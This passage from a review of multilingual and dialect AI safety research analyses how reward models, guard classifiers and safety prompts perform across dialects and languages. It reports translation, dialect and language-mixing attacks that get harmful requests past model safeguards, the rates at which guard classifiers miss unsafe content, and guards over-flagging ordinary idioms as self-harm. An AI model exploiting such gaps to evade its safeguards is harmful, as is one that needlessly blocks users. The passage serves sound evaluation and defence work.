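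The researchers also compared the scores of matched texts directly. When the dialect was machine-made, all 17 reward models scored the mainstream version higher. On 2,365 pairs written by people, mostly tweets and their mainstream equivalents, six models scored mainstream English higher, nine scored the dialect higher and two showed no clear difference. The general bias against dialect may therefore be partly a bias against unnatural text. However, the human-written pairs had no prompts and differed from the chatbot answers that reward models normally score, so this comparison isn't conclusive either.

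### From a biased reward to a trained model

A common form of training raises the expected reward while penalising movement away from the starting model. If β is the strength of that penalty, the best trained model multiplies the odds of answer A against answer B by

e^((r_A − r_B)/β)

where r_A and r_B are their rewards. Suppose a mainstream answer and its dialect version start out equally likely, the dialect version scores 0.5 lower and β is 0.25. The odds against the dialect version become e² = 7.4 to 1, so its share falls from 50% to 12%.

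Training depends only on score differences between answers to the same prompt, so it is unaffected if a reward model scores every answer to a dialect prompt 0.5 lower. But Mire and colleagues found that all 17 reward models preferred mainstream answers even when the prompt was in dialect, so training would discourage replies in dialect. Some users may want that, as Mire and colleagues cite a study in which speakers of African American Language rated a chatbot that used it as less trustworthy than one that used standard English.

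The fall in accuracy affects which answer the trained model learns to give, whatever dialect the answer is in. The 17 reward models averaged about 78% accuracy in mainstream English and 74% in dialect. If every comparison moves the model one step towards the answer that scores higher, 100 comparisons produce a net 78 − 22 = 56 steps towards the better answer in mainstream English and 74 − 26 = 48 in dialect. Training would therefore help less in dialect, but it would move the model towards worse answers on average only if accuracy fell below 50%. It could still do so on individual prompts, such as the one about the PIN.

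All of this is inference, since Mire and colleagues did not train a model on these rewards.

### Covert prejudice and stated identity

Older evidence suggests that human feedback can improve how a model talks about a group without improving how it judges the group's dialect. Haq and Saldías summarise *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect* (2024), by Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues, which found that models expressed fairly positive stereotypes of African Americans when a prompt mentioned race, but made negative judgements when only the dialect implied it. The contrast was sharpest in models trained with human feedback, such as GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Those models were also newer than the others, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the feedback.

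In a similar comparison, Haq and Saldías asked both Gemma 3 12B and Qwen3-VL-8B to complete 2,219 unfinished Wikipedia sentences about gender, race, religion and politics. Some prompts began with a short biography, such as "I'm Black Male and a Sales Executive". Others had no biography but gave the instruction in African American English, Singlish (Singapore's English-based vernacular) or standard English.

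Qwen never refused. Gemma failed to complete the sentence 1,743 times, but only 38 of these were outright refusals. The rest were evasions, such as asking for the full prompt. The table gives the number of evasions for each version, out of about 2,200 prompts.

| Version of the prompt | Evasions |
|---|---|
| Biography of a Black man, standard English | 630 |
| No biography, African American English | 116 |
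| No biography, standard English | 95 |
| No biography, Singlish | 16 |

African American English drew slightly more evasions than standard English did without a biography, so its figure is not evidence of the "dialect jailbreak" that Haq and Saldías see in the low figures for dialect. Those figures are low mostly because the biography was left out. White and Singaporean biographies also drew evasions, 848 between them. The test sentences were not harmful requests, so the experiment does not show that dialect gets such requests past a model's safeguards.

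They also used a classifier to estimate the probability that each answer showed low regard for a group, and subtracted the value for the original Wikipedia sentence. Answers to Black and Singaporean profiles were less negative than answers to White profiles when the prompt stated the identity (by 0.005 and 0.008) and more negative when it used dialect (by 0.006 and 0.016). This fits the earlier finding about covert prejudice, but the differences are tiny on a scale from 0 to 1.

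### Harmful answers in five Arabic varieties

Abdelnasser and colleagues gave all six versions of their harmful prompts to three Arabic-centred models. The table shows attack success in per cent, with equal weight for each of 11 types of harm.

| Model | Standard | Saudi | Moroccan | Syrian | Lebanese | Egyptian |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALLaM 2 (7B) | 7.4 | 6.2 | 8.3 | 6.6 | 6.4 | 5.8 |
| Fanar 2 (27B) | 11.4 | 12.9 | 12.5 | 12.7 | 13.6 | 12.9 |
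| Karnak 1 (41B) | 21.5 | 24.1 | 25.9 | 25.7 | 26.6 | 24.8 |

Attack success rose by an average of 3.9 points in Karnak and 1.5 in Fanar across the five regional varieties, while the change in ALLaM was too small to distinguish from zero. Qwen 3.8 27B, a general multilingual model, was much safer in every variety, but its attack success rate rose from 1.3% in standard Arabic to between 3.4% and 5.9% in the regional varieties.

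Rates for some types of harm changed far more than the averages. For requests that infringe copyright and similar rights, Qwen's rate rose from 3.0% to between 17.5% and 33.1%. For requests about chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, Karnak's rate rose from 42.9% to between 50.2% and 59.3%, while ALLaM's fell from 19.5% to between 7.4% and 14.3%. Karnak and ALLaM were given the same translations, so translations that weakened or strengthened the requests cannot alone explain why the two models' rates moved in opposite directions.

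The test has no harmless prompts, so ALLaM's lower rate on weapons could come from better recognition of harm, more indiscriminate refusal or poorer understanding of the dialects. Native speakers have so far checked only a sample of the Egyptian translations.

The results also depend on which guard classifier judged the answers. Abdelnasser and colleagues compared the guards with human labels for 1,440 answers. Two people labelled the answers independently, and a third settled disagreements. The false-alarm rates below are calculated from the accuracy and recall they report.

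| Guard classifier | Unsafe answers missed | Safe answers flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard, strict setting | 11% | 18% |
| Llama Guard 4 | 77% | 4% |
| PolyGuard | 93% | 3% |
| Majority vote of the three | 71% | 3% |

The majority vote was much worse at catching harm than Qwen3Guard alone, because the two less sensitive guards could outvote it. The sample deliberately included many answers that at least one guard had flagged, so ordinary use would probably produce fewer false alarms and more misses.

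Abdelnasser and colleagues used Qwen3Guard as the judge for their main results. With Llama Guard 4 as the judge, Qwen 3.8's overall attack success rate rose from 0.3% in standard Arabic to 3.0% in Moroccan, but with PolyGuard it fell from 1.0% to 0.5%.

These error rates are weak evidence of how guards handle dialect, since 98.5% of the labelled answers were in standard Arabic. The models usually replied in standard Arabic even when the prompt was in a regional variety.

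### Guards on Arabic prompts

*ArabicDialectSafety* (Zaghouani, Biswas and colleagues, 2026) tested guards on dialect prompts written by people. Regional teams wrote 24,051 safe and unsafe prompts in six varieties. The teams kept the meaning the same across varieties where they could, but the prompts are not strict matches.

The best classifier was MARBERTv2, a small model already trained on about a billion tweets in Arabic dialects. After further training on the new data, it missed 79 of the unsafe prompts in the test set (about 2%) and flagged 64 of the safe ones (nearly 7%). The table gives its F1 scores, averaged over the classes, for separating safe from unsafe prompts and for naming the type of harm.

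| Variety | Prompts in the dataset | F1, safe or unsafe | F1, type of harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard Arabic | 11,619 | 0.96 | 0.91 |
| Syrian | 5,190 | 0.96 | 0.91 |
| Moroccan | 2,393 | 0.85 | 0.69 |
| Egyptian | 2,264 | 0.96 | 0.92 |
| Palestinian | 1,601 | 0.97 | 0.84 |
| Algerian | 984 | 0.95 | 0.80 |

The accuracy figures imply that the classifier missed about 13% of unsafe prompts in Moroccan Arabic and flagged about 13% of safe ones, compared with roughly 2% and 5% in standard Arabic. Moroccan prompts made up a tenth of the test set but about 40% of the errors.

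Moroccan had slightly more examples than Egyptian, so its share of this dataset cannot explain the gap. Zaghouani and colleagues blame a shortage of text from the Maghreb (north-west Africa) in Arabic models' pretraining data, but they did not test this explanation.

The mix of topics makes some of the comparisons unfair. In Palestinian and Algerian, every prompt about adult content was safe and every other prompt was unsafe, so a classifier could get a perfect score by recognising the topic. The safe Moroccan prompts were closer to hard negatives because they were about self-harm, violence and harassment, which were also common topics of unsafe ones. But standard Arabic and Syrian had safe prompts on those topics too, and the classifier did far better on them, so Moroccan does seem harder for it.

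### Guards on Singlish, Chinese, Malay and Tamil

*Lost in Localization* (Chua, Tan and colleagues, 2025) tested 13 guards on 1,341 Singlish texts and their translations into Chinese, Malay and Tamil. The Singlish texts came from local forums and from attempts to fool existing guards. The test did not include standard English versions, so it cannot show how much harm the guards missed because of Singlish itself.

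The main results are F1 scores. If c is the number of unsafe texts caught, m the number missed and f the number of harmless texts flagged, then

F1 = 2c / (2c + m + f)

Unsafe texts make up 76.6% of the test set. A guard that flagged everything would therefore get an F1 score of 2 × 76.6 / (2 × 76.6 + 23.4) = 87%, higher than the average score of any guard tested. A high F1 here is thus weak evidence that a guard raises few false alarms.

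The formula limits how many unsafe texts a guard could have missed, and the table gives this range for four guards, in per cent. A guard would be at the lower end of its range only if it had flagged every harmless text, and at the upper end only if it had flagged none.

| Guard | Singlish | Chinese | Malay | Tamil |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AWS Bedrock Guardrails | 35–50 | over 99 | 87–90 | over 99 |
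| WildGuard 7B | 15–35 | 32–48 | 68–76 | 98–99 |
| Llama Guard 4 | 43–57 | 51–63 | 36–51 | 24–42 |
| Qwen3Guard 8B | 15–35 | 8–30 | 5–27 | 7–29 |

Amazon's AWS guard was almost useless in Chinese, which has far more text online than Tamil, and Llama Guard 4 did best in Tamil. The amount of text a language has online therefore does not predict these failures well. Chua and colleagues had tried to fool five guards, including Amazon's, when collecting the Singlish texts, which probably lowered Amazon's scores.

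Chua and colleagues give an example of a false alarm. Singlish speakers may express frustration by talking about jumping onto the tracks of the MRT, Singapore's metro. People who know the phrase recognise the exaggeration, but most of the guards flagged it as serious self-harm. A Singlish speaker complaining about work could be blocked, or offered crisis advice, for using an ordinary expression.

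### Telling the model the dialect

An application that knows a user's dialect could pass it to the classifier. Zaghouani and colleagues tried this by putting the name of the dialect before each prompt. It raised MARBERTv2's F1 for the type of harm from 0.89 to 0.90 and left its score for separating safe from unsafe prompts at 0.95. Two simpler classifiers did not improve. Among four language models that classified prompts from a few examples, adding the dialect name changed most scores by 0.01 or less, but it lowered Llama 3.1 8B's score on the safe-versus-unsafe task from 0.74 to 0.70.

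Zaghouani and colleagues conclude that dialect labels mainly help encoders such as MARBERTv2, which turn text into an internal representation for classification. A gain of 0.01 is weak support for that. A prompt's wording usually reveals its dialect, so a label may add little information. The researchers don't compare results with and without the label for each dialect, and a gain limited to Moroccan would barely change the overall score.

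Zhou and colleagues had more success when they told the model to recognise African American English. The table shows GPT-4's percentage accuracy on exam questions with this instruction and some alternatives.

| Added instruction | Standard English | African American English | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 82.5 | 71.8 | 10.7 |
| Recognise the dialect | 81.7 | 74.8 | 6.9 |
| Answer as an expert teacher | 83.8 | 75.9 | 7.9 |
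| Several combined | 83.6 | 78.8 | 4.8 |

The instruction to answer as an expert teacher helped speakers of African American English slightly more than the dialect instruction did. The gap between African American English and standard English was smaller with the dialect instruction, partly because accuracy in standard English was lower. Zhou and colleagues tested exam questions, so it is unknown whether either instruction would reduce missed harm or unnecessary refusals.

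Developers could also use dialect labels to set separate thresholds, to give the worst-served dialect more weight in training, or to multicalibrate a guard. None of these studies tested those uses. A test would need harmless prompts in each dialect as well as harmful ones, including idioms like the one about the MRT.

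## A simulation in which safety instructions reversed their effect

The most direct claim that a safety measure backfires in some languages comes from simulated group conversations. In March 2026 Hiroki Fukui, a forensic psychiatrist at Kyoto University, reported four studies, totalling 1,584 runs of a simulation in which language models talk to one another. When more members of a group received safety instructions, the group did better on Fukui's main measure in English but worse in Japanese. However, that measure counts private thoughts as a sign of trouble, and in the largest study these thoughts account for the reversal.

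### Ten agents in a closed facility

Each run has ten agents, all played by the same model with different personas, such as a nurse, a former teacher and a security guard. They live in a closed facility under an authority that puts growing pressure on them over 15 turns, and each agent writes one message per turn. In turn 4 the authority demands that they describe their sexual feelings, in turn 5 that they accept physical intimacy, and in turn 12 that they decide whether to expel someone into freezing weather.

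Some agents also got a safety prompt of about 200 tokens, with a standard preamble, six principles (one forbids taking part in coercion) and a checklist for use before each reply. Fukui kept this prompt in English whatever the language of the conversation, because developers usually do so in real products. The first three studies used Llama 3.3 70B.

The safety instructions are in the prompt, so they don't change the model's weights, and nobody fitted them to pooled data. The model has already had safety training, and the simulation measures the effect of adding the instructions. For comparison, it also includes runs without them in every language.

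### The two indices

Both of Fukui's indices combine three counts from the text of a run:

- **Monologue (m):** the share of messages with a private thought, marked by parentheses or asterisks.
- **Sexual content (s):** the share with a word from a list of 32 to 40 sexual terms.
- **Protective content (p):** the share with a term from a list of 31 to 43, such as "dignity" or "support each other".

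Each count becomes a z-score, the number of standard deviations above or below the average. The index of collective pathology is then

CPI = z(m) + z(s) − z(p)

and the index of internal dissociation is

DI = z(m) + z(p) − z(s)

The idea comes from group therapy for sex offenders. Fukui treats monologue as withdrawal from the group, and a high DI as the pattern seen in a patient who says the right things without changing.

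Fukui compared the word counts with hand labels for 200 messages and found that they agreed well. But counting words doesn't distinguish refusal from compliance. For example, "I won't describe my sexual fantasies" could raise the count of sexual words as much as a description would.

The formulas for CPI and DI also overlap. Fukui (2026) notes in *Alignment as Iatrogenesis*, an earlier paper on a similar simulation, that the two indices add up to 2z(m). Half their sum is the monologue score, and half their difference, (CPI − DI)/2, is z(s) − z(p), the balance of sexual over protective content. The published averages can therefore be separated into these two components.

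### English and Japanese

The first study varied the share of agents with the safety prompt and ran each share 15 times in each language. The table gives the average CPI.

| Agents with the safety prompt | English | Japanese |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | +1.27 | −0.52 |
| 20% | +0.32 | −0.34 |
| 50% | +0.10 | +0.20 |
| 80% | −0.39 | +0.25 |
| 100% | −1.22 | +1.00 |

Fukui reports the effect as Hedges' g, the difference between two averages divided by the typical spread of the runs, with a small correction for sample size. In Japanese, CPI rose by 1.52 from the first row to the last, with a spread of about 1.92, so g was +0.77. The 95% interval is 0.06 to 1.92, so the true effect could be close to zero or very large. In English, g was −1.84, with an interval of −3.24 to −1.06.

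Fukui did not preregister this study. A pilot had suggested four other hypotheses, but the main runs confirmed none of them, and the reversal was a surprise. With 15 runs in each group, a real effect of 0.77 would reach statistical significance only about half the time, and significant effects in studies this small tend to be overestimates.

The agents' refusals show less sign of a backfire. When the authority ordered silence in turn 14, Japanese-language agents refused 74% of the time if all ten had the safety prompt and 52% if none did. In turn 5, groups in which every agent had the prompt refused forced intimacy more often in Japanese (74%) than in English (37%).

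Fukui argues that the Japanese refusals were weak. About 89% of protective messages in Japanese appealed to group harmony ("let us all protect each other"), compared with 41% in English, where more messages defended a particular person. On this account, the safety prompt produced more talk of harmony but left the coercion unchallenged. However, the share was 89% with or without the safety prompt. The classifier also checked for harmony first, so a message that both appealed to the group and defended someone by name was counted only as an appeal to harmony.

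### Sixteen languages

The second study extended the comparison to 16 languages and 1,174 runs. In English, Swedish, German, Polish, Spanish, Russian, Turkish and Portuguese, CPI was lower with ten instructed agents than with none. It was higher in Dutch, Italian, French, Japanese, Arabic, Thai, Chinese and Korean.

Fukui sorted the languages by whether CPI rose or fell, so the complete separation Fukui reports between the two groups was guaranteed. If the safety prompt did nothing in a language, chance would put that language in the rising group about half the time. Across the eight rising languages, the trend was too small to distinguish from zero, while the fall in the other eight was clear. These results are better evidence that the prompt fails to lower CPI in some languages than that it raises CPI in them.

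The paper's list of changes also doesn't match its averages. The largest listed rise is for Dutch, at +1.87, but the paper's averages for Dutch are −0.001 with no instructed agents and +0.192 with ten. The table below compares the listed changes with those calculated from the averages, then splits each calculated change into its two parts. Some rows are off by 0.01 because of rounding.

| Language | Change in CPI, as listed | Change in CPI, from the averages | Part due to monologue | Part due to sexual minus protective content |
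|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dutch | +1.87 | +0.19 | +0.60 | −0.41 |
| French | +1.23 | +0.44 | +0.84 | −0.40 |
| Japanese | +0.77 | +0.21 | +0.33 | −0.11 |
| Arabic | +0.69 | +0.12 | +0.61 | −0.49 |
| Thai | +0.31 | +0.05 | +0.04 | +0.01 |
| Russian | −1.83 | −0.69 | 0.00 | −0.69 |
| English | −2.49 | −1.03 | −0.37 | −0.67 |

In seven of the eight languages where CPI rose, the safety prompt lowered sexual content relative to protective content, as intended. In Thai, the eighth, the balance barely changed. CPI rose because the agents also wrote more private thoughts. Anyone who counted only what the agents said about sex and protection would conclude that the prompt helped in Japanese, though less than in English.

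Fukui also found that monologue explains the split between the two groups, and interprets the monologue as inner conflict that the agents cannot act on. To defend the index, Fukui tried 27 sets of weights for the three counts, and the groups remained separate in all of them. But none of those sets gave monologue a weight below one half. At one half, with the other weights unchanged, the average change in the eight rising languages falls from +0.19 to −0.06.

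DI has the opposite problem, because it rises when agents become more protective and less sexual. It rose in 15 of the 16 languages, and Fukui presents this as a nearly universal hidden downside of safety instructions. In English, monologue fell, so the whole rise in DI came from the improvement in content.

### Culture, language and rarity

Fukui considered power distance, a national survey measure of how far people accept unequal power, as a cultural explanation. Its correlation with the rise in DI was 0.47 (p = 0.064, interval −0.03 to 0.79). If the correlation is real, it would explain about a fifth of the variation between languages in DI, but it does not address the reversal in CPI. Individualism did not predict which way CPI moved, since the Netherlands, Italy and France all score high on it.

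The amount of training text did not predict the direction either. When Fukui split the languages by how much text each had in a large web collection, the split matched the CPI groups in only 10 of 16 cases. Japanese is itself a high-resource language. If the reversal is real, it shows that a safety measure can work differently in different contexts, but it gives little evidence about rare ones.

In the earlier paper, Fukui gives two possible reasons why Japanese might differ from English. Safety training may go deeper in English, or Japanese conventions of indirectness may make a cautious agent sound normal, so that the group never questions the silence. Fukui prefers the second explanation but says the data cannot be used to tell them apart.

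In the paper on the 16 languages, Fukui acknowledges a simpler possible explanation. The Japanese agents had to follow English instructions while speaking Japanese, and this mismatch may itself have changed their behaviour. No run paired a Japanese version of the safety prompt with a Japanese conversation.

### An instruction against conformity

In the third study, Fukui tried to correct the appeals to harmony by adding an instruction to address people by name and say what each of them needed. Agents used names more, and in Japanese the ratio of group words to individual ones fell from about 310:1 to 43:1.

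CPI nevertheless rose from −0.12 with the ordinary safety prompt to +0.43 with the added instruction in Japanese. Fukui calls this iatrogenic, meaning caused by the treatment. The difference is small (g = +0.33), and its interval, −0.41 to 1.16, includes a moderate improvement. DI also rose, to +1.12. The paper gives two different values for DI under the ordinary safety prompt, but with either, sexual content fell relative to protective content and only monologue got worse. Agents with the added instruction also refused the order of silence more often (62.5% compared with 37.6%).

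That 37.6% comes from the same condition that produced 74% in the first study, so refusal rates must vary a lot between batches of runs. The Japanese reversal did reappear in this study (g = +0.53), but with 15 runs on each side, the interval around that effect is roughly −0.2 to 1.3.

In a second phase, only two of the ten agents received the instruction. Their CPI was +1.74, against +0.14 for the other eight (p = 0.054). The paper says in one place that those eight had the ordinary safety prompt and in another that they had none, so the comparison with other groups is hard to interpret.

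### Other models

The fourth study ran the two extreme conditions on GPT-4o mini and Qwen3-Next-80B, with ten runs for each. The table gives g for ten instructed agents against none, with 95% intervals.

| Model | English | Japanese |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B (first study) | −1.84 (−3.24 to −1.06) | +0.77 (0.06 to 1.92) |
| GPT-4o mini | −1.21 (−2.38 to −0.45) | −0.50 (−1.27 to 0.37) |
| Qwen3-Next-80B | −0.62 (−1.64 to 0.21) | −0.14 (−1.10 to 0.68) |

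All three models moved in the expected direction in English, although Qwen's interval includes zero. Only Llama moved in the opposite direction in Japanese, and Fukui accepts that the reversal depends on the model. Ten runs are too few to rule out a smaller reversal in Qwen. GPT-4o mini was an odd choice for testing a monologue effect, because it wrote only 12 private thoughts across its ten fully instructed Japanese runs.

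As a check, Fukui had also required the safety prompt to raise protective language by at least 20%. The prompt failed this check in both models and both languages, though the paper gives conflicting figures for Llama in Japanese. The text reports a rise of 63% and a supplementary table reports 2%, and only the first would meet the threshold.

Two related papers by the same author add little support. In the earlier simulation, reported in *Alignment as Iatrogenesis*, Fukui gave the same Llama model a similar safety prompt in groups of four and found no consistent effect on CPI (g = −0.14, interval −0.58 to 0.29). That figure pools Japanese and English, so opposite effects could have cancelled out, but the separate counts show more monologue, less sexual content and more protective content in both languages.

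In *How Do Language Models Process Ethical Instructions?*, Fukui (2026) gave every agent the safety prompt, then added nothing, a short list of rules, rules with reasons, or an appeal to good character. In Japanese, the short rules raised Llama's DI (g = +0.80), and adding reasons lowered it again. The pattern did not appear in GPT-4o mini, Qwen3-Next or Claude Sonnet 4.5. Fukui describes the Llama result as a full replication, but it reuses existing runs and concerns DI rather than the reversal in CPI.

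### What a replication should change

No independent team appears to have repeated the simulation or published a critique of it. A replication should first write the safety prompt in both English and Japanese and test each version in conversations in both languages. If the reversal disappears when the prompt and conversation are in the same language, the English prompt caused it. Testing a neutral prompt of the same length would show whether any long instruction has the same effect.

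The three counts should appear separately. Native speakers who don't know which agents had the safety prompt should judge whether each message resists the coercion or goes along with it. They should also check the translations, which Fukui generated with a model. The Japanese comparison should be preregistered as the main test. An 80% chance of detecting an effect of 0.77 requires about 28 runs in each condition, or about 64 if the true effect is nearer 0.5.

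The simulation would need to include languages such as Swahili or Amharic, neither of which was among its 16, to show anything about rare contexts. It also did not isolate the effect of safety training, which would require comparing the same model before and after that training, with no safety prompt in either case.

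## Audits of released models and developers' own reports

An audit sends test prompts to a finished model and counts how often it fails. This can reveal a gap between languages, but because it tests only the finished model, it can't show whether alignment helped less in the language with more failures or made the model worse there. The smallest gap an audit can detect depends mainly on the number of prompts in each language.

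### How many prompts a comparison needs

If a model fails on a share p of harmful prompts, the chance of seeing no failures in n prompts is (1 − p)^n. For 100 prompts and a failure rate of 3%, that is 0.97¹⁰⁰, or about 5%. A perfect score on 100 prompts is therefore consistent with a true failure rate of nearly 3%.

Anthropic's *Transparency Hub* (2026), which summarises the company's own safety tests, reports that the small model Claude Haiku 5.5 responded safely to all 300 harmful requests about elections. Its true failure rate on such requests could still be almost 1%. If a developer split 300 prompts equally among seven languages, each language would have about 43, and a model that responded safely to all 43 in one language could still have a true failure rate of up to 7% in that language.

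Comparing two languages takes more prompts. For an 80% chance of detecting a real difference between failure rates p₁ and p₂ at the usual 5% level, the number needed in each language is roughly

n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

| True failure rates in the two languages | Prompts needed in each |
|---|---|
| 2% and 10% | 130 |
| 2% and 6% | 370 |
| 2% and 4% | 1,140 |
| 0.5% and 1% | 4,700 |

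A few hundred prompts were enough to expose the large gaps in older models, but safer models need much larger tests.

Using the same prompts in every language can reduce the number of prompts needed, because researchers can compare the two versions of each prompt, as in the dialect tests. In the best case, every prompt that fails in the safer language also fails in the other, and about 390 prompts are enough to distinguish a 2% failure rate from a 4% one. Asking the same question repeatedly helps less. If answers to the same prompt have a correlation of 0.6, ten answers to each of 315 prompts (3,150 in total) provide about as much information as single answers to 490 different prompts.

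### Errors in translation and judging

More prompts do not help if the measurement itself is worse in one language. Most audits use a language model to judge the answers. If the judge misses a share m of the harmful answers and wrongly flags a share f of the safe ones, the measured failure rate is

p(1 − m) + (1 − p)f

Suppose a model gives harmful answers 2% of the time in both English and Swahili, and the judge misses 10% of them in both languages. If the judge also wrongly flags 0.5% of safe answers in English and 2.5% in Swahili, the measured rates of harmful answers are about 2.3% in English and 4.3% in Swahili. The model then appears to give harmful answers nearly twice as often in Swahili, only because the judge wrongly flags more safe answers in that language.

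Translation errors can have a similar effect. Zhang, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?*, asked native speakers to rate the Chinese, Thai and Bengali versions of MultiJail's 315 prompts. The raters found noticeable problems in 106 of the 945 translations, 40 of them serious. In Bengali, for example, a question about hot-wiring a car became one about warming it up. There was little reason to refuse that question, yet the judge counted 57% of the models' answers as unsafe. In other cases, losing the original meaning could lower the failure rate, if the judge correctly rated the answer as harmless.

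### Sixty-one configurations in ten languages

Zhang and colleagues at Stanford University used MultiJail to audit 16 models from five developers. They ran most of the models at four levels of randomness in word choice, which gave 61 configurations. Each configuration answered every prompt ten times in each of ten languages, for a total of 1.9 million answers.

GPT-5.2 judged the answers. Two of the researchers also labelled 300 answers, only 30 per language, and agreed with GPT-5.2 on 93% and 97% of them. The choice of judge could still shift the results by a few points. For example, one GPT-4o mini configuration's failure rate rose from 6.6% to 9.7% when Claude Sonnet 4.5 was the judge. In a comparison of three judges, the judges disagreed more often about Javanese answers (16.0%) than about English ones (9.5%).

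A plain failure rate mixes several causes. To separate them, Zhang and colleagues used item response theory, which exam designers use to estimate pupils' ability and the difficulty of questions at the same time. Here the models are the pupils, the harmful prompts are the questions, and a safe answer is a correct one. The probability that model j answers prompt i safely in language L is

P(safe) = σ(α_i [(θ_j + δ_jL) − (β_i + γ_L + τ_iL)])

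where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)) turns any number into a probability.

| Term | Meaning |
|---|---|
| θ_j | how robust the model is in English |
| δ_jL | how much more or less robust this model is in language L |
| β_i | how hard the prompt is to handle safely in English |
| γ_L | how much harder prompts in language L are in general |
| τ_iL | how much harder this prompt is in this language than the other terms predict |
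| α_i | how sharply the prompt separates safer models from less safe ones |

For a model with θ = 1 and a prompt with β = −0.5 and α = 2, the probability of a safe answer in English is σ(2 × 1.5) = 95%, since δ, γ and τ are zero by definition in English. If δ is −0.2 and γ is 0.3 in Swahili, the probability falls to σ(2 × 1) = 88%. If the prompt also has a τ of 1 in Swahili, perhaps because of a bad translation, it falls to σ(0) = 50%. An ordinary failure rate would not show which of these terms caused the change.

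The terms can partly substitute for one another. If every prompt is harder in Swahili, the cause could be a high γ or 315 high values of τ. To separate the two effects, Zhang and colleagues chose 40 prompts that behaved similarly in all the languages and held their τ close to zero. They also used a statistical method that pulls most other values of τ towards zero unless there is strong evidence against this.

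Zhang and colleagues tested their method of choosing prompts on simulated data. It worked well when about equal numbers of prompts were harder and easier in a language. When half the prompts were harder and none were easier, 60% of the chosen prompts were unsuitable, slightly more than random selection would give. The real data resemble the balanced case, with 59% of the gaps positive and 41% negative, but they estimated that split with the same method. The separate values of γ and τ are therefore less certain than the failure rates.

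### Models that failed most in English

English had the highest failure rate of the ten languages in 22 of the 61 configurations. The table gives the range of failure rates across all languages for each developer's configurations.

| Models | Number of models | Configurations | Failure rate | Configurations worst in English |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT (OpenAI) | 3 | 12 | 4.2–6.6% | 0 |
| Claude (Anthropic) | 2 | 5 | 2.3–4.4% | 2 |
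| Gemini (Google) | 6 | 24 | 3.5–11.8% | 0 |
| Grok (xAI) | 4 | 16 | 5.3–28.1% | 16 |
| DeepSeek | 1 | 4 | 2.9–3.0% | 4 |

GPT models often failed most in Swahili or Javanese, as earlier research would predict. Grok instead failed more often in English (22.0% of prompts) than in Javanese (15.4%), Swahili (14.7%) or Bengali (12.3%). The difference was largest in the versions that do not reason before answering, which failed on 35.4% of English prompts and 18.8% of Bengali ones.

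Grok's results are too far apart to be chance. DeepSeek's are less convincing, because a 3% failure rate is about nine prompts per language, and one or two prompts could change which language came last.

Grok might have seemed safer in Bengali or Javanese because it did not understand the question. Zhang and colleagues had another model look for answers based on a misunderstanding, which made up 4% of the total in Javanese and less in Swahili and Bengali. Excluding these answers raised Grok's Javanese failure rate only to 16.1%, six points below its English rate. Over-refusal is harder to rule out, because MultiJail is meant to contain only harmful prompts. Refusals always count as safe, even though GPT-5.2 rated 45 of the 315 prompts as mostly or entirely harmless, including one that asks how to stop criminals from using a stolen credit card number.

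On a second set of prompts, XSafety, a similar number of configurations failed most in English (22 of 53). However, eight Grok configurations dropped out of this group and eight GPT configurations joined it, so the language in which those 16 did worst depended on the prompts.

The 61 configurations are also not independent, because changing a model's randomness setting barely changes how it treats each language. When Zhang and colleagues kept one configuration per model, six of 16 failed most in English. That proportion is almost the same as before but much less certain, with a 95% interval of about 15% to 65%, compared with 24% to 49% if all 61 are treated as independent. The 16 models come from only five developers, and five of the six that failed most in English are Grok or DeepSeek models. If language made no difference, each of the ten languages would have the most failures in about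 one model in ten.

Grok also distorts the average over all configurations, in which English is the least safe language. Its 16 configurations add 5.8 points to the English average and 3.9 to the Swahili one. Ten of the 16 models failed most in a language other than English, so the average alone could mislead a reader into thinking that English speakers are generally served worst.

The audit refutes the claim that rare languages always fare worse, though that claim fitted earlier models well. Lemofouet and colleagues cite the 2023 experiment on GPT-4, in which translating harmful requests into low-resource languages got past its safeguards 79% of the time, compared with less than 15% for high-resource ones. The claim also fits some newer evidence, including a test they describe in 12 Indian languages, in which safety declined steadily as the amount of text in a language fell. Whether a rare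 language gets worse protection now depends on the developer as well as the language. Zhang and colleagues suggest that differences in how developers balance helpfulness and safety may explain Grok's results, but they have not tested this. None of the 16 models is among the strongest now available, so newer versions may behave differently.

### Gaps on particular prompts

Rare languages stood out more clearly in the prompt-specific term, τ. After allowing for the general difficulty of each language, 44% of the prompts outside the comparison set were harder in Javanese than in English, and 34% were harder in Swahili. The share was 17% to 27% in the other seven languages. Models also changed their answers to repeated prompts more often in low-resource languages, so testing each prompt only once gives noisier results in those languages.

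Zhang and colleagues found the largest gaps in questions about theft, and suggest that models transfer physical ideas between languages less reliably than abstract ones. But most of the apparent problem with theft comes from one unusual question, about hot-wiring a car, which produced seven of the 15 largest gaps. Among the 100 largest gaps, the theft entries have an average τ of 4.0, the highest of any category. Without those seven, the average would be 2.1, and theft would rank fourteenth of 17 categories.

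Translation quality explained only about 1% of the variation in τ, though serious mistranslations were more common among the largest gaps. Native speakers examined 30 prompts with extreme values of τ despite perfect translations, and identified a cultural or conceptual mismatch in 12 of them. For example, a request for a named person's Social Security number refers to a US identifier with no exact equivalent in some countries.

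*Emerging Practices for Multilingual Evaluations for CBRN and Advanced Cyber Risks* (2026), a brief from the industry group Frontier Model Forum, recommends adapting tests to local norms where translation is not enough. Translated English prompts also miss local dangers that English speakers never ask about. Lemofouet and colleagues describe a study of Hausa in which an open model from OpenAI recommended toxic local products as safe for people.

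Tests in one language at a time also miss people who mix languages. The Frontier Model Forum lists mixed-language prompts and unusual scripts among the ways to get past safety filters, but many people write this way without trying to evade anything. Lemofouet and colleagues note that mixing languages is normal in much of Africa. They cite a study in which mixing languages got past the safeguards of GPT-4, now an old model, in 40% of attempts.

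An audit can also help predict which answers will be unsafe in a language it has not tested. When Zhang and colleagues left one language out of the data, their statistical model could still predict the unsafe answers in that language with an AUROC of 0.875, using each audited model's robustness and each prompt's difficulty in the other languages. The τ term added nothing, because estimating it requires answers in the omitted language. A developer could use this method to choose prompts for a first test in Amharic, but not to find problems specific to Amharic.

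### Languages in developers' safety tests

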